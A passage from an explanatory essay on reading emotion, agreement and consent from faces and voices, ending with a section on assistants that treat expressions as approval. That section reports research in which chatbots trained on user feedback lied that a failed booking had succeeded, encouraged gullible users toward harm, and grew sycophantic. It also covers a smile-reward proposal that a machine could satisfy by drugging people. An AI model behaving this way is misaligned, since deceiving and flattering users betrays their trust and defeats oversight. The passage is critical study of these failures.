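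Both hotline studies used a trained person's assessment of the call as the criterion. This is better than asking listeners how sad someone sounds, but it doesn't show who later attempted suicide. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) found that performance varied substantially with how the researchers defined risk and which model they used.

### Emergency calls

Researchers often cite call screening as a reason to develop emotion recognition, then test their systems on actors. *Unrequited Emotions* (2026) lists a 2009 paper that did this with EMO-DB, a collection of acted German speech. Some collections made for emergencies are also partly acted. *TaigiSpeech* (2026) describes one in which 40 actors simulated emergency calls, including the effects of pain and shortness of breath.

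In *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition*, Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers (2021) trained and tested the same type of model separately on improvised scenes by American actors and on real calls to a French medical emergency service. With four emotion categories, its average accuracy across the categories was 63% on the acted scenes and 45.6% on the real calls, compared with 25% for guessing. The gap was smaller when the model only had to distinguish anger from neutral speech (81.1% on the acted scenes and 76.9% on the calls).

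The real and acted clips also differed in other ways. The real clips were in French, had poorer sound and lasted 1.7 seconds on average, compared with 4.4 for the acted ones. The emergency-line clips also had a fear category where the acted clips had sadness. But any system that screens emergency calls has to handle short clips and bad phone lines.

Deschamps-Berger and colleagues excluded from the test the 322 of 807 callers (40%) whom annotators had judged neutral in every clip. Some of them may have been calm, since people also call the service for advice. *Multiscale Contextual Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition in Emergency Call Center Conversations* (2023) points out that a caller may also be a neighbour or a stranger phoning on the patient's behalf. A steady voice could therefore belong to a bystander standing next to someone having a heart attack.

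### What should follow from a flag?

The evidence supports using signs of distress to prompt a person to check. *TRIDENT* (2025) proposes such a system for emergency calls in the Caribbean but doesn't test it. If the caller's voice suggests distress, the call moves up the queue and a dispatcher assesses it. The system also considers what the caller says, so that someone who calmly describes a serious emergency doesn't have to wait. If the software can't understand the speech, that is a further reason for a dispatcher to listen.

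The FDA (2025) took a similar view of pain software. In October 2025, it allowed PainChek Adult onto the US market to assist trained staff, but not as a stand-alone diagnostic tool. It warned that a falsely low score could leave a patient's pain untreated.

A false alarm does little harm if the only result is that a nurse looks in or an assistant asks, "Are you all right?" It does more harm if the software calls the police or reports a user to an employer, and a positive predictive value of 23% or 5% would be too low to justify either.

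A calm face or voice is weak evidence that someone is all right. People in pain may show it only in bursts, depression can make a voice quieter, and frightened people sometimes freeze. Suppose a man tells an assistant that he feels hopeless, and his words alone make it 60% likely that he is depressed. If Kintsugi's 2025 tool then found no signs of depression in his voice, and its usual error rates applied to him, the probability would still be about 37%. Even if he sounds calm, the assistant should respond to what he said.

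## Can agreement or consent be read from behaviour?

People often hide a lie and sometimes hide distress, but they usually want others to notice that they agree, so they nod, say "yeah" or answer without hesitating. Software designed to detect agreement can therefore use signals that people give on purpose. But people also give many of these signals just to show that they are listening.

### What does a nod mean?

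Researchers call a listener's short responses, such as nods and "uh-huh", backchannels. *MultiMediate '22* (2022) introduced a contest for software that detects backchannels and estimates how much agreement each one expresses. Amer, Bhuvaneshwara and colleagues (2023), in *Backchannel Detection and Agreement Estimation from Video with Transformer Networks*, used the contest's recordings of 24 group discussions about controversial topics. Their software measured how each person's gaze, head position, action units and posture changed from frame to frame. Half of the clips ended with a backchannel, and the software correctly identified whether a clip did 66.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

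Annotators had also scored how much agreement each backchannel expressed. The software's mean squared error was 0.0604, so its estimates typically missed the annotators' scores by about 0.25 points. In preliminary tests, its mean squared error was 14% lower than that of the organisers' simple program. These figures measure how well the software predicted the agreement that annotators perceived, and nobody checked the annotators' scores against what the listeners thought of the argument.

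Vocal signals help somewhat in identifying agreement. An older study, *Can Prosody Aid the Automatic Classification of Dialog Acts in Conversational Speech?*, tested whether a program could distinguish agreements, such as "that's exactly right", from backchannels using only features such as length, loudness and pauses. The program was right 69% of the time. Agreements tended to be longer and louder.

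A nod is ambiguous even when software detects it perfectly. *Head, posture, and full-body gestures in unscripted dyadic conversations in noise* (2025) defines nodding as a signal of "reception and agreement", but a person can understand a proposal and still reject it. *Real-time Generation of Listener Nodding via Prediction of Kinematic Parameters* (2026) describes an avatar that gives small nods while the speaker seems likely to continue and larger ones when the speaker says something new. In one conversation, it gave a larger nod when the speaker mentioned living alone. A human listener who nodded then would be showing understanding, since the speaker had not proposed anything to agree to.

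Head movements also mean different things in different cultures. In Bulgaria, many people nod for "no" and shake their heads for "yes". Elsewhere a head shake usually means disagreement, but it can also express confusion or uncertainty.

The surrounding conversation often makes clear what a nod means. A user who nods while an assistant reads out a draft email may only be following along. If the assistant then asks "Shall I send it?" and the user nods again, the second nod is an answer, though the two may look identical on camera.

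### What would a perfect emotion reader add?

Philosophers disagree about what consent is, and the answer partly determines whether a device that identified every feeling without error would help to establish consent.

*Consent Does Not Require Communication* (Alexander, Hurd and Westen, 2016) defends the mentalist view that consent is just an attitude. It replies to Tom Dougherty, who holds that consent, like a promise, requires both the attitude and its communication. John Kleinig treats consent as a communicative act.

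The accounts give different answers about a woman, Maya, whose neighbour takes her ladder.

| Account | Maya has silently decided that he may take it | Maya said yes but had privately decided against it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent is an attitude | He has permission | He does not have permission |
| Consent is a communicative act | He does not have permission | He has permission |
| Consent requires both | He does not have permission | He does not have permission |

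The device would be most useful if consent is an attitude, but even then its evidence would be indirect, because the attitude is closer to a decision than to a feeling. Hurd, for example, describes it as intending that the other person do the act. Maya may find her neighbour irritating and still have decided to let him use the ladder.

If consent is a communicative act, knowing Maya's feelings cannot replace the missing "yes". Her tone could still matter as part of what she communicates. A heavily sarcastic "Sure, help yourself" is a refusal, and a system that missed the sarcasm would mistake it for consent. The system would need to recognise what Maya wanted her neighbour to understand, which may differ from how she felt.

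On Dougherty's account, evidence that Maya lacked the attitude would give her neighbour a reason to doubt her "yes" and ask again. But if she had said nothing, even proof that she was delighted to see him with the ladder would not give him permission.

### Voluntary, informed and competent

Consent also has conditions that concern neither feelings nor signals. Largent, Morain and Karlawish (2026), in *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, explain how medical researchers try to meet them. The researcher discloses the relevant information, helps the person understand it and makes sure that the decision is free of coercion or undue influence. The person must also have the capacity to decide, which involves four abilities:

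- comprehension, or grasping what the information means
- appreciation, or seeing that it applies to oneself
- reasoning, or weighing the options
- choice, or communicating a consistent decision

Someone who compares a randomised drug trial to flipping a coin understands how it works, while someone who says "I could receive the placebo" appreciates what it means for them. Researchers assess both by asking questions, and one widely used interview takes about 15 minutes. Largent and colleagues warn against inferring incapacity from a dementia diagnosis or relying on a general test of memory and thinking. Capacity depends on the decision, so the same person may be able to consent to an interview but not to a trial of an experimental drug.

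No particular facial expression shows that these conditions are met. A patient may smile as she joins the trial because she wrongly believes that everyone in it gets the drug. She is happy and willing, but she has not given informed consent. Another patient may understand the trial, dread the injections and sign the form with a grim face, and her consent is valid. Software that identified both women's feelings correctly would still be wrong about who had consented if it picked the happier one.

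Some conditions for consent concern the conduct of the person who receives it. According to *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022), which proposes criteria for AI researchers, that person must not have misled or subjugated the one who gives it. A camera pointed at a patient's face would not record what her doctor told her the day before.

No published study appears to have tested whether software can tell from a face or voice that someone consents. The nearest test, in *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), used written stories and asked eight language models to judge consent obtained by lying. Some lies were "essential", about what the person was agreeing to, and others were "material", about another fact relevant to the decision. Seven of the eight models judged that victims had consented more fully after material lies than after essential ones, and seven judged that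 the material lies mattered more to the victims.

This odd combination matches the pattern in human judgments but conflicts with legal doctrine. The models had therefore learned something about how ordinary people think about consent. But the stories described the lie, and an expression does not reveal that kind of fact.

### Handing over an unlocked phone

*When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019), a paper on consent in human-robot interaction, discusses what a robot should do if it cannot establish a person's actual consent. The robot could ask the person or settle for apparent consent, which it infers from their behaviour. Research on police searches shows that apparent and actual consent can differ widely.

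More than 90% of police searches in the United States rest on consent rather than a warrant or probable cause, according to *Citizens found to often act against self-interest in granting police consent* (Greco, 2024). Courts ask whether a reasonable person would have felt free to refuse. *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024) tested how well people can answer that question.

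In one experiment, researchers asked people to unlock their phones and hand them over so that someone could read their web search history, and 92% complied. Among other participants, who only imagined the request, 27% said they would allow it. A second experiment found a similar gap for bag searches. The gap persisted in a third experiment, which used a more representative sample and paid participants for accurate predictions.

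Greco reports that 94.57% of people complied in one of the experiments. People who had only imagined the request guessed that 43.79% would comply, while those who had just faced it guessed 67.30%, which was still too low. Those who had faced it also reported feeling less free to refuse than the others had imagined. Bohns told Greco that in the phone study two weeks passed before anyone said no.

Bohns concludes that people are acting against their preferences. If the 27% figure reflects what people want, at least 65 of every 100 people handed over their phones unwillingly. But predictions are an imperfect guide to preferences. Someone who objects to the idea in the abstract may not mind much when a friendly researcher asks. Reluctant consent can also be valid, so the experiments do not show how many of the searches were improper. Police officers, though, probably exert more pressure than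 researchers do.

Handing over an unlocked phone is a much clearer act than nodding or speaking pleasantly, but it still seems to be a poor guide to what people want. The experiments measured what people did and how free they felt, but not their expressions, so they cannot show whether reluctance was visible. People who find it awkward to refuse have a reason to hide their reluctance. If a developer labelled everyone who complied as "consenting", the software would learn to recognise compliance, whether or not people had freely agreed.

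### Misread interest

Research on sex has examined these problems most closely, because mistakes there can do grave harm. *Sexual Consent Across Diverse Behaviors and Contexts* adopts a definition of sexual consent as a "voluntary, sober, and conscious willingness" to do a particular thing with a particular person in a particular context. This willingness is distinct from desire, since a person can feel desire and still decide against sex. Someone who notices only the desire will miss the decision.

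Observers sometimes give too much weight to the wrong signs, such as clothing. In *A Dress Is (Still) Not a Yes*, Landwehr, Landwehr and Schmidt (2026) showed 284 heterosexual men pairs of photographs of the same woman, one with a flirtatious expression and one with a rejecting expression, and asked which showed her as more likely to flirt with them. The men chose the rejecting face 5% of the time when she wore revealing clothes in the flirtatious picture, and 11% of the time when she wore casual clothes in the flirtatious picture and revealing clothes in the rejecting one.

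The men then listened to an erotic story and did the task again with new pictures. Their error rate stayed at 5% when face and clothing matched but rose to 14% when they conflicted. Every man heard the story between the two rounds, so tiredness or growing carelessness may explain part of the rise. The task was also unusually easy because the women had posed as if rejecting "an obnoxious suitor". A polite refusal in a bar would probably be harder to recognise.

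People also disagree about whether nonverbal behaviour can show consent at all. The review *Beliefs and Violent Behavior in Interpersonal Relationships of Young Adults* describes a study in which 550 people rated combinations of behaviour. Among the women, 43.1% said none of the combinations indicated consent, compared with 20.3% of the men. Labels for a "consent detector" would therefore depend heavily on who supplied them.

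In *The Effectiveness of Affirmative Sexual Consent Cues*, Upadhyay, Lavis and Proeve (2025) asked students to read about a sexual encounter in which a woman initiates sex with a man. In one version he pushes her away and shakes his head. In another he tries to keep his clothes on, avoids eye contact and looks uninterested. The students rated these two versions as about equally non-consensual, and much less consensual than a version without clear signs. Men gave higher consent ratings than women in every version, although only 36 men took part.

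This suggests that people can recognise a subtle refusal once they notice it. But readers learned from the text that Jeff looked uninterested, so they did not have to work that out from his face. When the students ranked six signs by how well they communicate refusal, they put pushing someone away first, and an uninterested expression and averted eyes last.

Long-term partners seem to understand each other better. *New study challenges the idea that sexual consent is widely misinterpreted* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes two studies of couples in China by Xin Shi and Emily Impett. In one, 235 couples described their most recent sexual encounter, and in the other, 103 couples kept diaries for 21 days. When one partner reported feeling more willing, the other tended to perceive more willingness. Contrary to a common theory, men did not overestimate their partners' willingness on average, while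 women overestimated it slightly.

These are some of the best results for reading consent from behaviour. But the partners also knew each other's habits, had usually talked, and tended to assume that the other felt as they did. Couples also rely on their shared history. *Sexual Consent in Committed Relationships* lists "We love each other" and "We have had sex before" among the reasons people could give for believing that a partner was willing. Software that observes a stranger for a few seconds has none of this information, and even a partner who has it can be wrong on a particular night.

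### Immobility during assault

Some people involuntarily become unable to move or call out during an assault, a state clinicians call tonic immobility. *Tonic immobility during sexual assault* (Möller, Söndergaard and Helström, 2017) reports on 298 women who had visited an emergency clinic in Stockholm within a month of a rape or attempted rape. The women rated statements about their reactions, such as freezing, being unable to move although nobody was restraining them, or being unable to scream. On the study's scale, 70% reported significant immobility and 48% extreme immobility.

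The exact percentages are uncertain. Only 317 of 1,047 eligible women agreed to take part, and they described the assault an average of about 19 days later. The scale also asks about numbness and fear of dying, so a woman could score high without having been completely still. But earlier studies also found significant immobility in 37% to 52% of victims, and Möller and colleagues think those studies may have undercounted because they asked people long afterwards.

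One plausible explanation is that fear can block the brain circuits that control action. Danby reports evidence for this in a University College London summary of work by Patrick Haggard and colleagues. The Independent's *Tonic immobility* quotes Möller as telling the outlet Broadly that what looks like "passive consent" is very likely a normal biological reaction to an overwhelming threat.

Other people can misread a freeze reaction. Anduze, Shaw and colleagues (2024) point out in *Men's Perception of Women's Passive Sexual Responses Impacts Their Decision-Making* that men can mistake a woman's passive response for consent. Courts may also need help to understand the reaction. *Unconscious or for Other Reasons Incapable of Resisting* examined 67 Norwegian verdicts, 11 of which explicitly mentioned a freeze reaction. The court called an expert to explain it in only one case.

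Emotion software could easily make the same mistake by classifying a still, silent person as "neutral" or "calm" because it detects little movement and no raised voice. A system that treated a lack of visible distress as agreement would fail people when they were in the greatest danger.

### When someone cannot say yes or no

The case for relying on behaviour is strongest for people who cannot explain what they want, such as young children and some people with advanced dementia. If carers and researchers considered only words, these people would have no say in what happened to them.

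In research ethics, assent is a person's agreement to take part when they lack the capacity to consent. It may be nonverbal, but Largent and colleagues say it requires at least a minimal understanding of what will happen and is not enough to authorise enrolment. Someone with legal authority, such as a relative, must also consent. Dissent is an objection, in words or behaviour, and the person normally does not have to give a reason or show that they understand the study. If the objection continues after a reasonable effort to address it, researchers should usually respect it, even if the relative has consented. They should usually also exclude a person whose response remains ambiguous.

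Infants cannot assent in this sense because they do not understand the study. But they can show distress, and *A Tale of Two Capacities* says researchers should treat physical signs of distress as possible dissent in both children and vulnerable adults.

Signs of refusal count for more than signs of acceptance partly because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let *p* be the probability that a person objects, *H* the harm of continuing against a real objection and *L* the harm of stopping unnecessarily. Stopping is the better choice when

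*p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*)

If *H* is nine times *L*, as it might be when a researcher wants to film someone, the researcher should stop once the chance of an objection exceeds 10%. A worried look could justify stopping, but a smile would rarely make anyone 90% sure that the person was willing. The threshold rises when stopping is also harmful. A person with dementia who refuses washing may develop an infection or burns from urine, so a carer may have good reason to try again later or in a gentler way.

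Refusals can also be easier to observe than emotions. For *Nurturing Attentiveness* (2024), Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues filmed 14 people with advanced dementia as carers helped them with tasks such as brushing teeth and shaving. They looked for 13 signs of refusal, such as turning away, clenching the mouth, pushing and saying no, and found at least one in 32% of the five-minute sections of footage. Two researchers who scored the same footage agreed closely on how long the signs lasted (0.905 on average, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Someone who pushes away a toothbrush is reacting to the toothbrush, so an observer doesn't need to identify the person's emotion before pausing.

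Most carers were attentive and adjusted to the person they were caring for. One resident said "oh dear" before having her teeth cleaned, agreed after some reassurance, and later asked "Do what?" when she lost track. But some carers struggled to interpret what the person was communicating, or continued despite the person's discomfort. The carers chose tasks they thought the person would not mind having filmed, so refusals may be more common in ordinary care.

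Knowing a person helps in judging from their behaviour whether they agree. A carer may know, for instance, that one resident hums when she is anxious and another when he is content. In *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads*, researchers consulted relatives, the responsible nurse and the carers who worked most closely with each person before filming people with dementia. They asked for assent again close to each recording and left out anyone whose response was uncertain or who seemed displeased.

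Even experienced observers can disagree about how to respond to a behavioural sign. Largent and colleagues note that someone who walks out of an examination room may be objecting to the study or agitated for another reason. *Overcoming hurdles to intervention studies with autistic children with profound communication difficulties* recommends treating all behaviour as meaningful and asking parents for advice. When children cried or shouted, its researchers offered a break, a toy, a video or a treat, which was often enough for testing to continue. These offers may have resolved a passing upset or overcome a real objection. Largent and colleagues warn that addressing someone's distress is "not license to cajole" them.

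Software might help a carer by learning one person's usual signs of refusal and pointing out any the carer misses, much as pain detection tools prompt staff to check on a patient. It would need testing with that person, and the carer would still have to find out what was wrong. None of this supports inferring acceptance from the face of an adult who can answer a question.

### How data-protection law treats silence

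The law often requires people to show their consent actively. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines consent to the use of personal data as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The regulation's introductory text says that silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent. An organisation that relies on consent must be able to prove that the person consented, and the person can withdraw consent at any time.

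A nod could be a clear affirmative action if it answered a specific question, but a relaxed face while a privacy notice is on the screen could not, because the person has done nothing to signal agreement. These rules cover personal data, so they do not decide whether an assistant may send an email. Policies on sexual conduct take a similar approach. Dougherty's *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence* quotes Yale University's rule that consent "cannot be inferred from the absence of a 'no'". Yale requires a clear "yes", which may be nonverbal.

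Even an explicit "yes" covers only what the person could understand when they said it. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that people can agree to let a company train an AI system on their data, but cannot meaningfully agree to everything the system might later produce from it. For example, someone who lets a company record their voice may not foresee that a model could imitate it.

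## What goes wrong when an assistant treats expressions as approval?

A voice assistant that can send emails, book flights and delete files needs its user's approval for some of those actions. Because asking takes time, a developer might have the assistant skip the question and proceed whenever the user sounds content.

### What assistants do with tone today

As of late 2026, the tone features that companies advertise are more modest than that. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* says developers using Gemini voice models through the Live API can switch on "affective dialog", which lets Gemini adapt its response style to the user's expression and tone. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* says more cautiously that the model "attempts to understand and respond" to them. Android Authority's *Gemini Live's native audio model helps it speak more like a human* (2025) reported that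 "adaptive and expressive" speech was also reaching Google's phone app.

The Live API accepts video too, but at no more than one image per second. At that rate, a model would miss many brief expressions and the timing that helps separate posed smiles from spontaneous ones.

OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model for assistants that take actions during a conversation. Developers can make it sound calm while solving a problem, empathetic with frustrated users and upbeat after a successful action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new voice model brings GPT-5-level reasoning to real-time conversations*. At China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July, one company showed a tutoring agent that changes its wording and pace as a student's mood shifts. Noise in the hall made emotion readings less stable and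 accurate, according to 第一财经's *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026).

These features change an assistant's manner, and mistakes there usually do little harm. A soothing voice may irritate a user who isn't upset, for example. Mistakes would do more harm if an assistant also used the same signals to help decide whether to go ahead with an action, or if developers used them to train later models.

When a single model processes the user's speech, generates the reply and calls the tools, the user's tone may affect the assistant's actions even if the developer wanted it only to make the assistant's voice gentler. A user's voice can already stop an action in Google's service. If the user interrupts, the software cancels the response and discards any pending tool calls, regardless of how the user seems to feel.

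### Deciding whether to go ahead

Suppose an assistant is about to take 1,000 actions, 50 of which users do not endorse, and a detector checks for objections with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. These figures are generous, since Kintsugi's depression tool had 71% sensitivity and 74% specificity.

| | Not endorsed | Endorsed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as an objection | 40 | 190 | 230 |
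| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detector catches 40 of the unwanted actions, misses 10 and raises 190 false alarms. Only 17% of its flags are correct, so if the assistant asks after every flag, most of its questions are unnecessary and users may start saying yes without listening. If it acts without asking whenever there is no flag, it takes the 10 unwanted actions that the detector missed.

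Whether that is acceptable depends on the action. Let *q* be the cost of interrupting the user with a question and *H* the harm of an unwanted action. If the user's answer always settles the matter, asking is worthwhile when the chance of an objection, multiplied by *H*, is greater than *q*:

- With no detector, the chance is 50/1,000, so the assistant should ask when *H* is more than 20 times *q*.
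- After a flag, the chance is 40/230, so it should ask when *H* is more than about 6 times *q*.
- Without a flag, the chance is 10/770, so it should ask when *H* is more than 77 times *q*.

The detector therefore changes the right decision only when *H* is between about 6 and 77 times *q*. If a question takes five seconds, that range covers mistakes that take between half a minute and six and a half minutes to fix. Adding the wrong song to a playlist takes less time to fix, so the assistant needn't ask even after a flag. Deleting a family's only copy of its photographs does far more harm than any mistake in that range, so the assistant should ask even if the user sounds cheerful and the detector raises no flag. The same applies to other irreversible actions, where the ten misses do the most damage.

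The detector would also tend to miss objections from the same people. Suppose 10 of the 50 objections come from users who hide their displeasure or whose faces and voices show little. The detector catches 4 of these and 36 of the other 40, so its average sensitivity is still 80%. But someone in the less expressive group who objects to 20 actions in a year can expect the assistant to miss 12 of those objections, compared with 2 for another user who objects as often.

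Some users' faces or voices might not show what they feel because they have a condition such as Parkinson's disease. Others might mask their feelings out of politeness or fear of someone else in the room. Listening for longer would not help much, because the detector fails for the same reason each time.

### What has the user noticed?

A smile, even when correctly recognised, shows how the user feels about what they noticed, which can differ from what the assistant did. If an assistant says "Your flight is booked" and the user smiles, the user is reacting to that sentence and may not know that the ticket is for the wrong day.

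In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users. When the chatbot tried to book a ticket, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot admitted the problem, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage users from travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. Reading a real traveller's face would not have exposed the lie, because a traveller who believed it would probably have looked pleased.

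Ratings from real users show a related pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, looking for signs that a conversation had led someone to adopt a false belief or act against their own values. Conversations with signs of an adopted false belief got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Those in which people had acted against their values got a much lower share, and those users had often expressed regret. The ratings seem to have depended on whether users realised something was wrong.

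Regret can also come after the first reaction, so that reaction won't show it. In a separate sample of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives. Many soon regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Any pleasure they had shown at the draft could have been sincere, but it would not have been endorsement, because endorsement has to last after the person reflects.

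The assistant's delivery can also affect the user's reaction. If a voice model announces each completed task in an upbeat tone and the user answers brightly, a developer who counts that answer as approval is partly measuring the effect of the model's tone.

### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed using people's expressions to make very intelligent machines safe. Engineers would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then "hard-wire" what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that the machines would be rewarded when people were happy and penalised when people were unhappy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, quotes the proposal in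 *Magical Categories*.

*SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes and answers an objection to the idea that Yudkowsky had posted on a mailing list that year. Yudkowsky wrote that a machine could satisfy the goal with a drug that made everyone euphoric, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", and that it would appear to work until it had the power to do such things. In a later book chapter, he asked whether the machine would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces", since a network trained on smiling people might respond to the pictures in the same way. He compared this to a well-known story about an army network that was meant to detect tanks but had learned to detect cloudy days.

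Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognizes human expressions very accurately. His *Reply to AIRisk* points out that even simple networks can learn to tell tiny smiley faces from human faces. Yudkowsky answered that a network the size of a planet would still have confused tanks with clouds if trained on the same photographs. More computing power does not help when the examples fit both the intended rule and a wrong one.

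Hibbard also withdrew the idea of hard-wiring the recognition and suggested that machines should keep learning to recognise people and their emotions. Hibbard (2012) recalls in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that by 2008 he wanted machines to value people's "long-term life satisfaction".

He had a good answer to the literal smiley-face objection, since current models can easily tell a cartoon from a person. But accurate recognition does not solve the problem of the drug, because the drugged people would really be smiling and might really feel happy. A machine rewarded for happy expressions has an incentive to produce them by any means it can find, including ones that people would reject if they understood them. Long-term satisfaction is a better goal, but a camera cannot detect it from a momentary expression.

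### Learning from faces

Expressions can still help a machine learn, at least in simple settings. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested this with a simulated taxi on a grid. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. The 17 participants who watched it received its earnings, so they had a reason to care how it did. They knew that the researchers were recording their reactions, but not that software would learn from them. Their reactions were therefore implicit feedback, which the system would treat as approval or disapproval even though the participants hadn't offered it as such.

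The software measured action units and head movements, and a neural network estimated what the taxi had just earned or lost. The researchers then used its estimates to rank the three kinds of object from best to worst. They scored each ranking by Kendall's τ:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Here *C* is the number of pairs in the right order and *D* the number in the wrong order. Three objects make three pairs, so a ranking with one pair reversed scores (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Guessing scores 0 on average.

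Six members of the research team first tried the task themselves, watching the participants' faces without knowing what the objects were. They averaged 0.21, and only one clearly beat chance. The network also did significantly better than chance on recordings it had not trained on, although these showed the same 17 people.

Ten new people then watched a taxi that learned as it drove. It started by treating every ranking as equally likely and updated the probabilities after each reaction:

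P(ranking | event, reaction) ∝ P(event | reaction, ranking) × P(ranking)

The taxi then followed a good strategy for whichever ranking was most probable. In nine of the ten sessions it earned more than random driving would have, and in seven the ranking that ended up most probable led to the best driving. In another test, 14 of the original participants watched a robot sort rubbish. The software averaged their reactions to each of eight clips and ranked the clips by how positive the reactions were. This ranking correlated with the robot's actual results (τ = 0.70).

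These experiments had an unusually good criterion because the researchers knew what each event was worth to the people watching, so the results are some evidence that faces reveal whether an outcome was good or bad for someone. But smiles, which made up a large share of the reactions, were not strongly related to either good or bad events. Nods and frowns were more useful. Individual gestures barely distinguished a $1 loss from a $5 loss, so an assistant might notice that something was wrong without knowing whether it was trivial.

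The setting was also much easier than ordinary life. Participants sat in a quiet room and watched the taxi closely, only three kinds of event mattered, and all three were visible. Most participants were computer science students, with an average age of 20. Reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. If someone is cooking while an assistant reads out a message, a frown in that interval could be a reaction to the food. The robot result also relied on pooled reactions from several people, while a personal assistant usually has only one person to watch. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that software outside the laboratory would also have to determine whether a reaction was related to the machine.

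Written reactions are easier to interpret than faces, but even they are an unreliable guide for training. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for feedback in users' follow-up messages to a chatbot. Training on the content of this feedback improved answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) uses stricter rules for what counts as a verdict on an answer. Sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort rather than the result all count as unclear. A system that scored faces would have an expression to score in each of these cases, and might treat it as a verdict.

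### When approval becomes the goal

Companies have already trained assistants on a simpler kind of approval, clicks. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the hearts that people can add to its chatbot's replies. Users gave a heart to about one message in 1,000. The researchers trained one model to predict which replies would get hearts, then trained the chatbot to score well on predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

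| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages with "bye" in them were twice as likely as average to get one. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still typing. Replies also became more cheerful. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, which is a particular problem for an assistant that needs to know what its user wants.

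The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to about 128. The chatbot changed noticeably for everyone to please slightly more of the few people who click. Han and colleagues considered the version with the smaller weight a reasonable compromise, since it gained hearts but lost less helpfulness and didn't repeat goodbyes.

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. It had made other changes at the same time, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. Before the launch,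 some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response, then began to withdraw it within days.

People may not object to flattery even when it affects how they treat others. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed personal conflicts with AI models. Those whose model took their side became less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

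The most worrying results come from simulations. Besides the booking test, Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated therapy clients who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When only 2% of the clients rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving the rest sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed nothing unusual, and adding safety training did little to prevent the behaviour. But other language models played the clients, and the descriptions hinted at who was gullible more clearly than real users would.

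Training on human preferences does not always make matters worse. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Claude wrote up to 32 replies to each prompt, and the researchers picked the one with the highest score. The share of replies that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions changed little. A broader goal may therefore protect users better than approval alone, although it did not correct the problem in this test.

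### From clicks to faces and voices

None of these experiments trained a conversational assistant on users' faces or voices. Cui and colleagues showed that a taxi could learn from faces in a simple task, and the studies of clicks show what can happen when a chatbot learns to please users. No one has tested whether people's expressions while talking to an assistant are informative enough to train it, or whether the trained assistant would elicit pleasant expressions by flattering people or by doing better work. Nor has anyone shown that it would learn to identify vulnerable people by their voices and target them.

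There is reason to expect more trouble from expressions than from clicks. People choose whether to click and rarely do, while a camera could record a reaction to every sentence. A model would therefore have far more feedback to exploit, from people who never meant to give any. The heart experiment also suggests that a cheerful tone is an easy way to please people, and it might well make them smile too.

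Expressions could also reveal some flattery that clicks don't. A user might wince while politely giving a thumbs-up to a gushing reply. If the readings are very noisy, a model may learn little from them, good or bad. A developer would have to run an experiment to see which effect is stronger, and measure success by something other than the expressions themselves.

### Users who know the software is watching

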